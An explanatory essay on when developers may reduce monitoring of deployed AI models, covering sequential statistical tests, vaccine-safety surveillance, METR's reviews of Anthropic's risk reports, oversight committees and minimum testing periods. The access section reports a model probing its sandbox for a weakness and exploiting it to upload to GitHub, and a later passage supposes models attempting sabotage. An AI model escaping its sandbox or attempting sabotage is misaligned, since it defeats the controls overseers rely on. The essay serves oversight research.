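A tolerated rate of 0.2% means up to 40 harmed customers a week, and the company should be willing to defend that number in public. For medical AI, Dolin and colleagues suggest setting the tolerated fall in performance at the smallest drop that matters clinically. The company's equivalent is the number of wrong answers it can find and compensate customers for.

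The company measured recall by planting 100 chats with false statements among the real ones. Reviewers caught 90. If their true recall were 80% or less, the chance of catching at least 90 would be below 1%. The test therefore uses 0.16%, which is 80% of the tolerated rate.

Coverage also needs regular checks. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological threats that the company had missed for eleven months.

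### A clean spell, an update and a failure

By the end of week 5, reviewers have read the chats of 2,500 customers and found no harm. The stake is $7.41. A manager correctly points out that a fixed test with the same 4% error limit needs only 2,011 customers with no harm found, so the model would already have passed. But the company chose the betting test so that it could check the results every week. If it could use whichever test passed first, it would run the risk of error from both tests.

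The stake reaches $25 at customer 4,019, early in week 9. From week 10, reviewers read 50 customers a week. Monitoring for all other harms stays the same.

In week 14 the company installs a new model version. The old conclusion lapses, reviewers go back to 500 customers a week, and the stake returns to $1. The rule should also say that an update brings a stake above $1 down to $1 but leaves a smaller one where it is. Otherwise, a company whose failures had reduced the stake to 25 cents could release a trivial update to get back to $1. This is a little unfair to a company that has fixed the fault, but making up for a halved stake takes only about 870 more clean customers.

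The new version also passes, in week 22, and reviewers again drop to 50 customers a week. (The 5% applies to each version separately.)

In week 30 the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the chatbot's instructions. About 2% of customers ask about refunds, so 400 a week now get a wrong answer. Reviewers who check 50 customers a week with 80% recall find the first case after about 500 wrong answers on average, or nine days. At the old level of monitoring, they would have found it after about 50, within a day.

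Suppose the company discovers on the ninth day that the model has been quoting an outdated 30-day refund period. It restores full monitoring, searches the log for refund questions and honours the 30-day period for everyone who was misinformed. It also adds changes in its own terms to the list of events that void the reduction in monitoring. That event should have been on the list from the start, but no list will be complete, so the reduced level of monitoring should never be zero.

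At two minutes of reading per customer, reducing monitoring saved roughly 180 hours over about 12 weeks, but about 450 more customers were misled. That tradeoff is reasonable when the errors concern refunds that the company can pay, but it would be terrible if they concerned advice about medicines.

One confirmed harm does not prove that the model is over the limit. A model that harms 0.05% of customers would trigger a return to full monitoring about once a year, and a model exactly at the limit would trigger one about every 12 weeks. The company could require two confirmed harms instead, but it would then take twice as long to discover a real fault.

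### Vaccine surveillance with a preset end

Vaccine researchers already write rules of this kind. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with several healthcare organisations in 1990, and the network has checked new vaccines at short intervals since 2005. Its researchers compare the number of adverse events after vaccination with the number they would expect anyway.

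Wald's sequential test can do this, but only if the researchers name the increase in risk that they are looking for, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains. They rarely know it. Martin Kulldorff's maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, instead uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. If *c* events have occurred and researchers expected *u*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

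*c* ln(*c*/*u*) − (*c* − *u*)

or zero if *c* is no larger than *u*. The researchers raise a signal when this exceeds a critical value. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* stresses that they calculate the critical value before surveillance starts, from the error rate, the number of looks and the expected amount of data at each look.

Suppose monitoring will stop when ten events would be expected from an ordinary vaccine. With continuous checking and a 5% limit on false signals, the critical value is about 3.47. At the end, it would take at least 20 events to raise a signal. In betting terms, the stake has to reach about 32 instead of 20 because the best bet is chosen after seeing the data.

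The 5% is a limit on the chance of a false alarm, so a surveillance period that ends without a signal does not certify that the vaccine is safe. A vaccine that raised the risk by half would cause 15 events on average by the end, and surveillance would often finish without a signal. The preset end determines only when the intensive checks stop, and doctors and patients can still report problems afterwards. An AI developer could copy this design for the first months after a release, but would need a certifying test before claiming that the harm rate was low.

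The researchers also found that changes in record-keeping can easily mislead. In an early trial of the system, an old whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures in children than its newer replacement, though earlier studies had suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports strong trends over time in the seizure rates, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. For the same reason, an AI developer that improves its classifier between two model versions should run the new classifier on the old logs before comparing the two versions.

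Old data can change too. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most plans for repeated testing assume that results already tested stay fixed. At the phone company, a supervisor might later overturn a reviewer's verdict. If the company appealed only against findings of harm, the stake would drift upwards. The company should therefore enter each verdict once, after any appeal, and have a random sample of the "harmless" verdicts reviewed again in the same way.

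### Limited capability and METR's review

A developer may want to monitor a model less for reasons other than a clean record, most commonly that the model is not capable enough to do serious damage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's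 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

Limited capability can be a good reason to expect little harm from a model, but it gives no assurance about the next one. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one task out of 10,000 and succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000. It causes harm once in ten million tasks, so a million tasks will probably pass without harm. If a successor makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, it causes harm once in 20,000 tasks, which is 500 times as often. A developer that relies on limited capability should therefore count failed attempts too, because they are much more common than successes and show what a more capable model might do.

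The developer also has to know where the limit lies, which is becoming difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

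This matters less for an old model with fixed weights. A small model that cannot write a working exploit today will not gain that ability when more capable models are released, although better tools may let users get more out of it. A developer could reasonably leave out a costly monitor for a harm that the model has repeatedly failed to produce, as long as the developer reruns the capability test when new tools appear.

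### Access, replacement, cost and privacy

Limiting access reduces total harm even if the rate of harm per interaction stays the same. A developer that serves 50 companies under contract can also call each of them when something goes wrong. But a model's record with those companies doesn't show how it will behave with the public, and technical limits on what it can reach may not hold. OpenAI describes a long-running model that searched for an hour for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then used the weakness to upload work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, so the fact that the restrictions held for them was weak evidence that they would hold for a more persistent model.

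When a stronger model replaces an old one, most users leave, but the people who remain may be unusual. Suppose one user in 10,000 is trying to misuse the old model. If 99% of users move to the new model and all the misusers stay because the old one refuses less, one in 100 of the remaining users will be a misuser. The developer can reduce the number of checks as traffic falls, but should not reduce the share of traffic it checks until it knows who has stayed.

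Cost is a legitimate reason to monitor less, but it is not evidence about the harm rate. A developer that cuts checks to save money should therefore say so and state how much additional harm it expects to miss. Otherwise outsiders may think the developer cut them because it found the model safe.

Privacy is a better reason than cost to reduce monitoring, because the benefit goes to users. But reading someone's chats is as intrusive on the first day as after a year without problems, so privacy favours using the least intrusive effective method from the start rather than stopping on any particular date. For example, software could screen all chats, and people could read only the flagged ones and a small random sample.

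### Who should approve the reduction?

The developer knows its system best. Its engineers know which tools the model can use, which logs are incomplete and when an update is due. The developer also pays for the monitoring and will notice if it is wasteful. An outsider who pays nothing might demand full monitoring forever, at the expense of both users and the developer.

The developer gains from stopping monitoring early, while users suffer much of the harm if that is a mistake. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) similarly argues that outside scientists would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed than AI company employees, because the scientists would suffer from a loss-of-control catastrophe but gain much less from moving fast.

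Medicine handles this conflict with data monitoring committees. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes such a committee as a team of experts who regularly review a trial's data and advise the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration updated its advice in a non-binding draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (February 2024). US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent.

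The committee typically compares the treatment groups in closed sessions, and the sponsor does not see how each group is doing. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the FDA advises committees to keep separate minutes for open and closed sessions, and may ask for copies after the trial. An AI developer could not keep its staff as uninformed as a trial sponsor, because they need to see harmful answers to fix them. This matters less with a betting test, because looking at the data does not invalidate the result. The committee would be more useful for judgements such as whether an answer was harmful or whether an update was large enough to void the conclusion.

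In the medical model, the sponsor convenes the committee, and the committee only makes recommendations, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) notes. This weakness would carry over to AI. Gyges (2026) makes a much harsher version of this complaint about AI evaluators in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

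春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article on a Japanese news site, that Anthropic has since begun to give six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. The arrangement began in October 2026, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This answers part of the objection about access but not the one about authority. Anthropic can still redact confidential material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgement, which Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants to avoid. She argues that publishing the evidence also lets other scientists tell a careful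 evaluator from a friendly one.

If the rule is written in advance, the developer and an outsider can share the decision. The developer drafts the rule, and the outsider approves it before any data arrive and keeps a copy. The developer may increase monitoring at any time but needs the outsider's signature to reduce it. The outsider must sign if the model has passed the test and no voiding event has occurred. This prevents the developer from changing the limit after a failure and the outsider from repeatedly extending monitoring after a pass. At the phone company, the outsider could be a consumer body that spends a few hours a week on this. For a frontier model, the outsider would need technical staff, access to the logs and some power that the developer can't revoke, so it would probably have to be a regulator.

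### Minimum testing periods

Some people would rather set a minimum time than negotiate over evidence. Outside evaluators have often had very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and seven with an early version of GPT-4.5 in 2025. METR had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for ten business days (METR, 2026).

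Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled how such waits would affect AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with the best model already in use. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A 60-day wait could still give evaluators eight weeks more than they often get now.

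*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wait before public release widens the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can examine, and that internal use may be the most dangerous. The post tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) likewise asks companies to address risk throughout development. A minimum period should therefore start before internal use, as Amodei's does. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that, at least for misalignment, regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than a single assessment when a model is released.

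Neither objection addresses the statistical problem, which is that days are a poor measure of evidence. Sixty days of steady use without a serious incident are still compatible with a rate of one every 20 days, and 60 days without use provide no evidence. A legislator who wants evidence should require a minimum number of monitored uses and a minimum number of hours of attack by experts.

A minimum time is still worth requiring alongside those numbers, because some harms take time to appear. If the phone company replaced its human reviewers with an AI monitor that read every chat, it could collect its 4,019 clean customers in a day and a half, before most of them had received a bill. A minimum of two monthly billing cycles would give them time to notice if the chatbot had quoted the wrong price.
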